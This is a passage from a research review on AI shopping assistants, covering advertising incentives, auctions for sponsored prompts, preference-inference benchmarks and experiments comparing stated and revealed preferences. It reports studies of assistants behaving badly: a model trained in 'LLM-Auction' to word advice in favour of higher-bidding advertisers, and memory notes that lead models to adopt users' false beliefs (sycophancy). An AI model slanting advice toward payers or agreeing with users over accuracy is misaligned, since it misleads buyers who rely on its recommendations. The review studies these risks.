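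*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) studies a platform that earns a higher commission on one product than on another and decides which to display prominently. It finds that disclosing the rule for prominence makes consumers better off when their initial beliefs about the products are moderate. In other circumstances, disclosure helps the platform sell more of the high-commission product, because consumers who know the rule interpret a prominent position as the platform intends.

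Competition can reduce or increase steering, depending on how similar the rivals are. *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) compares a monopoly with two rival platforms that can divert users by showing them advertising before the content they came for. If the rivals are close substitutes, users leave easily and both platforms divert less than a monopoly would. If the rivals differ moderately, both divert more. Better service would then increase each platform's audience by a smaller percentage than it would a monopoly's, so each gains more by earning more from each user. If they differ greatly, each behaves like a monopoly. An assistant that holds years of notes about a buyer is hard to replace, so competition would tend to restrain its steering less.

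Charging users gives a company another reason to limit diversion. People pay less for a service that wastes their time, so the company bears part of the cost of diversion. Hagiu and Jullien find that a platform charging a positive fee diverts users less than one that cannot charge. They cite the moderate advertising on the subscription website of *The New York Times* and the far more intrusive advertising on the free Forbes site. Diversion is still profitable, though, when an advertiser offers more than the user loses.

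Most AI companies sell several plans, and advertising on the cheap ones can affect people who never see an ad. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that sets the quality, advertising and price of every plan together. Advertising makes answers less useful, for instance when a sponsored comparison favours a product that fits the buyer poorly. It also pays for a useful free service for people who would otherwise have none. But it makes the middle plans worse, which leaves top subscribers with a less attractive alternative and lets the company charge them more for the same ad-free service. A moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers as a group better off than either a ban or no limit.

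Unlike real subscribers, those in this model cannot switch to a rival company. The assumption that advertising pays has better support. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its ChatGPT advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026. They also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27 percent said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. If people acted on this, a company that steered buyers would lose some of the information that makes its assistant useful.

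### Auctions for questions and answers

Search engines sell ad space beside their results, and an assistant could also sell influence over the conversation itself. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about running shoes. She may run on trails or roads and be a beginner or experienced, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Another sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30.

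Given how likely each type of runner is to buy, showing a runner an ad without asking her anything is worth an average of $15 to the trail advertiser and $9 to the road advertiser. Suppose the assistant first offers the prompt "I am looking for trail running shoes". If she clicks it, the trail ad is worth $30, and if she doesn't, the road ad is worth $18, for an average of $24. A narrower prompt about experienced trail runners yields an average of only $20.25.

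Bhawalkar and colleagues recommend choosing the question and the ad in one auction. Each advertiser pays for the loss its bid causes the others, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. Separate auctions for the question and the ad can produce a worse result, with no limit on how much worse.

The runner probably benefits from the broader prompt too, since she sees a more relevant ad. But the auction adds up only the advertisers' gains. Her interests count only if they affect the chance that she buys, and no advertiser would bid for a question that might lead her to keep her old shoes.

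A helpful question also doesn't always earn the platform more. In an ordinary auction where the winner pays the second-highest value, the platform in this example would collect $9 if it asked no question. After the broad prompt, it would collect nothing, because only one advertiser would still want to reach the runner. A minimum price could recover some of the money. Bhawalkar and colleagues, all three affiliated with Google, caution that advertisers' influence over a conversation needs the "utmost care" and say they are not describing their employers' plans. Perplexity, an AI search company, has already experimented with sponsored follow-up prompts.

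*LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a language model trained to write answers that give more prominence and a more favourable position to advertisers who bid more. In one test, an advertiser of American ginseng bid 41 and an advertiser of a herbal tea bid 1. The bids had almost no effect on the original model's answers, while the trained model favoured higher bidders. In such a system the bid can affect the wording of the advice, so a buyer would find it hard to separate the advertisement from the answer.

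Keeping ads separate from the assistant's answer is feasible. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the model write its answer first and the platform then insert pre-checked, labelled ads between sentences. Advertisers bid on broad topics such as hotels and never see what the user wrote. With 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 possible positions, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. In their survey of 48 people, 65 percent found advertising in AI answers unacceptable and several worried about hidden ads. The design addresses that worry, but a company could still train its assistant to bring up topics on which advertisers bid more.

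### Assistants with no stake in the sale

An independent assistant may steer buyers because other companies exploit its mistakes. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a marketplace with one platform, six sellers and an AI agent that buys for consumers. The agent tended to favour products near the top of a list, whatever their quality. Without communicating with the sellers, the platform learned by trial and error how much to let their payments affect the ranking. The sellers, who didn't communicate with each other either, learned how much to pay and how aggressively to word their descriptions.

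Consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, fell by 37.1 percent compared with a market that ranked products by quality. When only the platform adapted, it fell by 27 percent. When only the sellers adapted, it rose by 9.6 percent, because better sellers had higher margins and could afford more polished descriptions. The sellers' tactics still helped consumers slightly when payment had a weight of two-thirds in the ranking, and hurt them only when the ranking depended entirely on payment.

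Affonso based the agent's biases on tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The harm disappeared in simulations without those biases, so the result depends on whether newer models still favour the top of a list. It also depends on better sellers having more to spend on their descriptions.

Even an assistant that always finds the best product may not benefit buyers as a group, because sellers adjust their prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models assistants that can look beyond the products a platform carries. Depending on what those outside products are, the assistant can help consumers and hurt the platform, help both, or help the platform and hurt consumers overall. Even when both benefit, some consumers are worse off, partly because products on the platform become more expensive.

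The spread of personal assistants does not necessarily make other advisers more trustworthy. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an outside adviser can spend money to appear more credible. Wider use of personal AI can strengthen or weaken the incentive to do so, depending on whether extra trust matters more when people consult an AI or when they don't.

### Which changes would the buyer endorse?

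Suppose two commuters both come to want $400 studio headphones after months with the same assistant. One has wanted for years to get more out of music, while the other had asked for help spending less. Both buy the same thing, but the change is welcome only to the first, and only their meta-preferences show this. Ashton and Franklin criticise the penalty in the 2022 simulation for ignoring such differences, since it compares both commuters with the same random lists.

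People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call this a preference-change preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The music lover might be glad to have learned a new preference by comparing recordings, but resent the same preference if the assistant had produced it by hiding the cheaper pairs.

An assistant could ask before it tries to broaden someone's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. Ashton and Franklin accept that this would not end manipulation, because a system might change a person's meta-preferences first and then get sincere consent. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but how easily a system could change them is an open question. Franklin and colleagues hold that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a mild wish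 to care less about sound would not justify hiding good headphones from someone who loves them.

To measure a system's influence, researchers also have to decide what to compare the changed person with. Carroll and colleagues examined eight standards in their 2024 paper and found a serious weakness in each. Five of them, applied to the commuter, are:

| Whose judgment counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
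| Hers at each moment | Rewards an assistant for giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | Ignores any objection she had at the start |
| Hers at the start | Can hold her to old tastes after she has good reason to change |
| Hers as she would have been without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping her develop better tastes than she would have alone |
| Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as without the assistant | May allow the assistant to do nothing at all |

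Respecting a person's original wishes can make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The comparison with life without the assistant is probably the most natural one for shopping, but it is hard to define. The simulation used random lists as a practical stand-in, but no real shop offers them. Without an assistant, the commuter would still see advertisements and retailers would still choose which headphones to show her, so sellers would partly shape her "natural" tastes too.

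## Benchmark tests of how well assistants infer and update preferences

To measure how often assistants misread people when nobody is trying to steer them, researchers need a record of what each user prefers. Real conversations don't include one, since people seldom say what they want and almost never say when they stop wanting it. Most benchmarks therefore use fictional users and conversations.

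### A user whose preferences are known in advance

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. Its generator first sets the user's preferences and then has a language model write conversations to match, so the right answer is known from the start.

Each simulated user has a background and a set of linked preferences, so a change in diet, for instance, can alter the choice of restaurants. The generator moves through a six-month calendar and adds life events such as a career change or a diagnosis. Each event has a 15 percent chance of changing the user's preferences, and when it does, it changes two to five related ones. The user then mentions the event in a conversation without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may hint at them. A finished history averages about 4,300 turns, roughly the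 length of a 400-page book.

One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she likes to be comforted with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and wants a "confidence jolt". The model under test reads her history and picks one of five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan. Another reply is an uplifting story, which would have been correct in September, and the remaining three use other styles.

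The four wrong answers include the user's old preference to make mistakes easier to interpret. A model that had lost track of the user's preferences would spread its mistakes evenly over the four, so 25 percent would fall on the old preference. A higher share suggests outdated-preference errors, in which an assistant serves a preference the user has since dropped.

Li and colleagues had five models try each question without the full history and kept only the questions that all five got wrong, which left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. It also makes the test much harder than ordinary use, and a model can score below the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

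### How often events change what people want

To set a realistic rate of preference change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after the experience. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

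Of 470 planned events that took place or were under way, 17.5 percent were followed by a marked change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The share rises to 45.7 percent with a threshold of two points and falls to 6.6 percent with a threshold of four. Some ratings would have moved without any event, and the estimate does not subtract them. The participants were also not typical shoppers, since nearly all were under 40 and 86.9 percent worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, if tastes can change this much in two weeks, an assistant that keeps its notes for years will probably accumulate many that are out of date.

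### Where the models went wrong

The best of 25 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below 20 percent. All 25 did slightly worse when the user's preference had changed, with average accuracy of 25.1 percent, compared with 27.9 percent when it had not. So the models' main difficulty was working out what the user wanted at all, whether or not it had changed.

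The old preference accounted for 29.2 percent of wrong answers, more than the expected 25 percent. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter to let in easier questions, average accuracy rose to 38.9 percent and the best model reached 73.7 percent, but the old preference's share of wrong answers rose to 54.3 percent. Everyday requests are not filtered, so outdated preferences may account for a larger share of an ordinary assistant's mistakes than the main result suggests.

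Li and colleagues also gave 200 of the questions to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
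| Only its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Adding a single sentence in which the user said that a particular preference had changed, and what it was now, raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon. The event that changed the preference was already in both models' input, but they often failed to infer the change from it. Cutting the history to about a twentieth of its length did not help, so length is not the main obstacle.

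The evidence for this is stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini. As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the sentence with an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox. GPT-6 Astra's score barely moved, but Gemini's rose by 4.6 points, so part of its 11-point gain with the original sentence may be chance. GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even with the new preference spelled out, so it has trouble applying preferences, not just inferring them.

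The questions are mostly fair. For 60 of them, three people read the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference. The majority agreed with the official answer on 86.7 percent of these questions, but all three agreed with it on only 70 percent. Some of the models' wrong answers are therefore ones a sensible person might also choose.

Commercial assistants usually keep notes or search for relevant passages instead of rereading everything. Neither method helped much. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 percent when it saw only the ten turns that a standard keyword search returned. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, less often than picking the same number of turns at random would have. If the commuter mentions that she now works from home, nothing in that remark resembles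 a later request for headphones, so the search may miss it and the assistant may keep recommending pairs for a noisy train.

### Stereotypes and other people's tastes

People often reveal preferences while asking for something else. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users who do this, for example by asking a chatbot to polish an email that mentions what they like to eat. Later the user makes a request, and the model being tested either picks the most suitable of four plausible replies or writes its own. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 were right 40 to 55 percent of the time.

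The OpenAI models in the test were more accurate when a user's preferences fit a stereotype of someone with the user's background. Their accuracy averaged 48.9 percent for those preferences, 41.6 percent for neutral ones and 33.0 percent for ones that went against the stereotype. When information about a user is missing, the models seem to default to what similar people usually like. An assistant that does this can look accurate on average while serving unusual buyers badly. Unusual buyers also lose out in the model by Besbes and colleagues, where a platform never discovers who would love a niche product.

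The models did worst when they had to separate someone else's tastes from the user's. They scored 17.5 percent on these cases, with a wide margin of error, compared with 42.1 percent when identifying users' own preferences. Jiang and colleagues included these cases because users often paste in other people's messages or try out made-up examples. Shoppers create the same problem when they buy presents, as the commuter did for her brother.

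Assistants can also mistake role-play for facts about the user. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,500 long dialogues from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Annotators verified what each dialogue reveals about the user. If a middle-aged professional once pretended to be a student, for example, an assistant should not describe him as a student on his résumé. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept fact and fiction apart in 84 percent of such tests and Gemini 3 Flash in 30 percent. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 26 percent by itself and in fewer with each of the seven memory systems tested. The memory systems probably lowered its score because a short note such as "is a student" records the claim but not that the user was role-playing.

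Xiao and colleagues also compared the notes that models wrote about users with the verified ones. They scored them with a standard measure,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of a model's notes that match a verified note, and recall is the share of verified notes that the model found. The best scores were 0.67 for writing notes from scratch and 0.78 for updating them after a new conversation. They look poor until one compares them with people. Two annotators who worked independently matched each other at 0.76 and 0.84. Part of the shortfall thus reflects real disagreement about what a conversation says about someone.

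Saving more notes does not necessarily produce a better profile of the user. EverMemOS, one of the memory systems, captured 93 percent of the verified facts, but only 5 percent of its notes matched a verified fact. A buyer correcting such a profile would have to delete many notes.

### Hints, questions and new situations

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a benchmark with 100 simulated users and 1,300 preferences. Each user expresses ten preferences in conversation, in versions that range from a plain statement to remarks, spread over several sessions, about good and bad experiences. Each user also has three preferences that never come up but follow from the others. For example, someone who chooses cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products would probably like eco-friendly cleaning supplies too.

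Scores fell as the hints became subtler and as more unrelated conversation came between the hint and the question. They also fell when models had to infer preferences from other preferences, so the models failed to generalize. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences helped. With that reminder, most models did better on inferred preferences than they had on expressed ones without it. The exceptions were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which were the strongest overall. A shopping assistant has to generalize whenever a buyer first shops in a category, because it has no earlier purchases there to copy.

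Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without any information about the user. Scores on true-or-false questions were closer to guessing, and the models differed most when they had to write their own answers, as a shopping assistant does.

An assistant can also ask about preferences that a buyer has not mentioned. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three hidden preferences and let an assistant ask up to ten questions. The users answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. Shopping had the lowest average success of the five topics. When users had three hidden preferences, the four models satisfied all three in 17 to 50 percent of shopping conversations, compared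 with 87 to 93 percent of conversations about medical care.

The order of the questions mattered. One user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini began with broad questions and asked about dietary restrictions in its third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, first asked about regions, particular dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. The models also often uncovered a preference but neglected it later in the conversation, or followed it only partly in the final answer.

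These models are small and old, each topic had ten users, and the AI judge, GPT-4o, followed its grading instructions in only 74 percent of conversations. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence of how current assistants perform. In a separate summary task, Tsaknakis and colleagues let users comment freely on drafts, and success rose to between 80 and 100 percent. Buyers can probably avoid much of the problem by volunteering what they care about, if they know what to mention.

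### When memory preserves a user's mistakes

Profiles store beliefs as well as tastes, and some of the beliefs are wrong. Suppose the commuter once told her assistant that heavier headphones always sound better. If the assistant saves this and later recommends a heavy pair because of that belief, it is showing sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement with users ahead of accuracy.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes this worse. They wrote conversations in which a simulated user voices a misconception, then asked a model a related question in a new session. They counted how often an answer that had been correct without any history switched to the user's mistaken view. The model could see either the whole earlier conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

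| What the model could see | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The notes did far more harm than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the systems compress a conversation, keeping the user's claim but dropping the context that corrected it. In further tests on the moral questions, the rate under Mem0 was almost the same whether or not the assistant had originally disagreed with the user, but it fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent when the user conceded the mistake. A buyer who changes her mind should therefore say so, because the assistant's notes may leave out even a good correction it made.

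The effect on science questions was small. Most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, but those questions still called for judgment, as much shopping advice does. A saved opinion might therefore have more influence on whether an assistant says a pair of headphones is worth $300 than on what it says about battery life. When the user had been right, the notes had a similarly strong effect in the other direction, leading the model to correct 72 to 87 percent of its initial mistakes on moral questions.

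Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on facts in *MemSyco-Bench*. When they put a plausible but false memory before a factual question, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent. Their benchmark also covers cases where the assistant should not rank a user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. That rule is right for a factual comparison, but if the buyer wants to know which laptop she would enjoy, her attachment to one of them is relevant. The assistant has to work out which question she is asking.

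*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) produced the highest failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97 percent for sycophancy caused by memory and 53 percent for memories that intruded on an unrelated topic. Pulipaka and colleagues built the benchmark by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, so users would run into these failures much less often than the percentages suggest. The results do establish that nearly every model has these weaknesses.

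### Simulated users and few purchases

Most of the users in these benchmarks are simulated, with dialogue written by language models. AlpsBench uses real conversations but relies on GPT-5.2 for many of its test questions. A simulated user has a definite preference that the generator wrote down, whereas Slovic's experiments suggest that real people may form their preferences only when someone asks. An assistant that correctly infers every simulated user's preference could therefore still struggle with a buyer who hasn't decided what she wants.

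Few of HorizonBench's questions concern purchases. Li and colleagues matched its mix of conversations to how people use chatbots, and about three-quarters of it is emotional support, storytelling and romance. Many questions are about the style of a reply, such as a story or a plan, and involve no prices or stock. A model that misses a change in how someone likes to be comforted might do better with a change in shoe size, which is easier to state and check.

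Many of the scores are also old for this field. The published results for PersonaMem-v2 stop at GPT-5 and those for AlpsBench at GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, though GPT-6 Astra scored only 28.5 percent on HorizonBench. Assistants that help people shop are more likely to make the same kinds of mistakes than to match these percentages. A more direct test would check real ChatGPT memories against the people they describe, or compare an assistant's predictions with what those people later choose.

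## Experiments comparing what people say they want with what they choose

A traveller who tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get a very long layover that she never thought to rule out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on two ways of telling an agent what a person wants. One agent received a person's written instructions, another received a record of her choices, and both predicted what she would choose next.

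### Two agents for each person

Each subject first chose from 13 pairs of lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and odds. She then wrote a prompt instructing an agent to make similar choices for her. She had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at her own choices as she wrote. Next she decided whether an agent acting for her should use her choices or her prompt. Finally she chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would score the agents against these choices.

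Each subject earned $5 plus the outcome of one randomly drawn lottery, which either she or one of her agents had picked, so a careless prompt could cost her money. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts revealed nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

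| What the agent received | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt she wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

An agent with no information about her was right 65 percent of the time, because people often agree about which lottery is better. Giving an agent her prompt raised accuracy by six percentage points, and giving it her choices instead raised accuracy by nine. The difference between the two is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13, and both agents got more than a quarter of the choices wrong. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75 percent, so Claude probably used most of the information in them.

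Two choices were informative enough to equal the prompt if both were "hard", meaning that the lotteries in each pair had similar average payouts. Two easy choices provided too little information, because nearly everyone answers those alike. A shop's records contain many easy choices. If the commuter buys headphones for $90 when another shop sells the same pair for $120, an assistant learns nothing about whether she would give up some sound quality for comfort.

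### Why the prompts did worse

The subjects' prompts averaged 239 characters. Claude, given the same instructions and the same 13 choices, wrote prompts that averaged 1,546 characters and predicted about as well as the choices themselves. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payout. So a written description can contain the information needed for prediction, but most people left some of it out.

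But an AI system may not always be able to write a better description than people write themselves. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote scored 71 percent, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 scored 74 percent when it used the prompts that Claude had written.

Some preferences are also harder to put into words. Suppose a person prefers a small prize for certain to an 80 percent chance of a larger one. Standard economic theory represents this as

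u(small) > 0.8 × u(large)

where u is how much she values a prize. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(small) > 0.2 × u(large), so she should also prefer a 25 percent chance of the small prize to a 20 percent chance of the large one. Many people switch to the large prize instead, apparently because certainty matters to them in itself. Ellis and Huang tested each subject for four reversals of this general type. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal went with a drop of 4.1 points in the match rate from prompts and 2.6 points in the match rate from choices. A possible explanation is that these people weigh more considerations, which their choices reflect without their having to name them.

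The agent that relied on subjects' choices did better for 46 percent of them, the agent that relied on their prompts did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for 27 percent. Some of these differences must be luck, since a single question is worth almost eight points. Subjects had little idea which agent did better for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent handed their decisions to the better agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They did try to pick well, as 82 percent chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But they greatly overestimated the difference between the agents, and those who relied on their prompts were, on average, wrong about which was better.

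When a buyer's prompt conflicted with her past choices, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent. A buyer who asks to spend less but has a history of expensive purchases might therefore get different headphones from two assistants that have the same information about her.

### From lotteries to products

Lotteries make a clean test because the person and the agent see the same complete facts, and the outcomes are all money. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, whereas purchases seldom repeat so closely. A buyer can also mention needs that no purchase history contains, such as headphones with room for her glasses. But headphones differ in more ways than lotteries do, so a buyer has more to leave out. The experiment is good evidence that people write incomplete instructions, but much weaker evidence that an assistant should trust a purchase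 history over a request.

It also treats a person's later choices as the right answers. If someone misjudges the odds in the same way both times, an agent that copies the mistake gets a higher score. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it would be harder to tell which agent served a person well if temptation or the wish to make a good impression made the person's words and choices differ.

People's stated preferences may be more useful when they are specific. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people. They had said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants found strong in it. But their priorities did not predict how they responded to measurable text features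 meant to represent those qualities. Features the survey had not mentioned, including length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings.

Concrete complaints were more informative. People who had asked for more concise answers, sometimes in a previous conversation, gave less weight to length in their ratings, while those who had wanted more detail gave it more. For a shopping assistant, "lighter than my last pair" is probably a better guide than "comfort matters most".

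Personal information of any kind still improved predictions of which answers people would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points at most, while a better model of the participants as a group improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, but half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, too few to measure individual tastes well. Most buyers give an assistant even less information about their tastes in any one product category. The ratings also date from late 2023, when chatbots were much weaker than they are now.

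### Experiments with real goods

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop on Amazon's live website with its assistant Rufus. Each completed two tasks, such as finding a monitor for home or a waterproof hiking jacket within a budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks as a "digital twin" of each shopper, using a description of the person's background, personality, shopping habits and daily routine.

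The twins mostly agreed with their humans on whether to buy, but only about 2 percent of the pairs chose the same product. The twins' other choices may still have been good ones, because Amazon sells many similar monitors and a shopper might be equally happy with several of them. Nobody repeated a task, so the 2 percent can't be compared with how often one person would pick the same monitor twice. The shoppers also only added products to a cart, so they lost no money if they chose poorly.

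Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real money and goods. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend in an office marketplace where AI agents did all the trading. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking back with anyone. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

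One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had matched his taste exactly, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself. A short interview can easily leave out what a buyer already owns.

The employees' satisfaction is weak evidence that the agents served them well. Anthropic also ran trial versions of the market in which it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet, like the subjects in the lottery experiment, people often couldn't tell which agent had done better for them. They gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 ranked the weaker model's set of deals higher.

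The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude, so they may have been easier to please than ordinary shoppers. They also did no trading of their own to compare with the agents' trades. Since the Amazon experiment lacked payment and the office market lacked human choices, an experiment with both would show much more directly how well an agent buys for someone.

### Good picks that add up to a narrower taste

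An agent can always choose something a person likes and still change the overall mix of what she gets. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with data collected from 1,000 American Facebook users between 2007 and 2012. They drew pairs of pages that a user followed, such as Beyoncé and "Grilling Out", and asked GPT-4o to choose one. Neither choice could be plainly wrong, because the user followed both.

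A generic agent knew nothing about the user. A personalised agent knew her age and gender, ten other pages she followed, and a 20-line summary of her status updates. Matz and colleagues compared the agents' picks with pages drawn at random from the same pairs. They measured distinctiveness by how few people followed the chosen pages. In their data Eminem had 12,353 followers and Edith Piaf had 69, so picking Piaf counted as far more distinctive. For diversity, one measure was how evenly the picks were spread over categories such as music and sport:

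diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

where pᵢ is the share of picks in category i and k is the number of categories. An even spread scores 1, and picks that all fall in one category score 0. Twelve films divided equally between two of six genres would score 0.39.

Both agents favoured popular pages, the generic agent about two and a half times as strongly as the personalised one. Both also reduced the spread across categories, the personalised agent more so. The shifts were small, at most about a third of a standard deviation, but they all came from choices between things the user had already endorsed.

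In a second experiment, 348 people browsed catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and chose 10 to 15 from each. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number for them. This time the personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT. Other versions received the list of titles the person had just chosen and had to add new ones. Matz and colleagues also varied whether an agent picked everything at once or one title at a time. The table shows how much some of the agents differed from people in their picks, measured in standard deviations. "Variety of content" is a second measure of diversity, based on how much the descriptions of the chosen titles differed.

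| What the agent knew and how it picked | Distinctiveness | Spread over categories | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all at once | −1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Chat summary, all at once | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Past choices, all at once | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Past choices, one at a time | +0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Summary and past choices, all at once | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The generic agent's picks were far more mainstream than people's own but slightly more varied. When the agent had the chat summary, its picks were less mainstream than people's own and a little less varied in content. The paper's title says that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity, a claim that fits the Facebook data better than this experiment.

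Diversity fell most when an agent saw past choices and picked one title at a time. Each pick joined the list of past choices before the next one, so the agent was partly following its own earlier picks. Shopping assistants also usually buy things one at a time, over months. If an assistant records its own purchases as evidence of the buyer's taste, its choices could narrow in a similar way even if what the buyer wants hasn't changed. The agent that had both kinds of information and picked everything at once lost almost no diversity, so personalisation doesn't have to narrow a person's choices.

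People who chose an unusually varied set of titles were also generally no more likely than others to get a varied set from their agent. The main exception was the agent that saw their past choices, especially when it picked all the titles at once.

These comparisons have a weakness, because agents that saw past choices could pick only from the remaining titles. Matz and colleagues also did not measure whether people enjoyed the agents' picks. Some people might welcome a more focused list of podcasts, and variety hardly matters to a commuter who needs one pair of headphones. It matters more for clothes, food and books, where people often want something different from last time.

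### News feeds that people click on but don't endorse

Researchers have mostly used news to look for evidence of conflict between what people choose and what they value. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone reacted to a low-quality news source but gave that type of source one coin or none.

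By this measure, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had a gap, though a single reaction could be enough to count as one. Kim and colleagues excluded the four people without a gap and interviewed 20 of the rest in detail, so the interviews can show how people understand such gaps but not how common they are.

In the interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They then compared it with the same posts ranked by how many reactions each had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and placed more trustworthy sources near the top. One participant called the feed ranked by reactions a "war zone". Another recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many similar ones.

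Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so deliberately, because they thought as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. A shopper who values durability but can't tell which brands last has the same problem, and an assistant that just followed her picks would not solve it.

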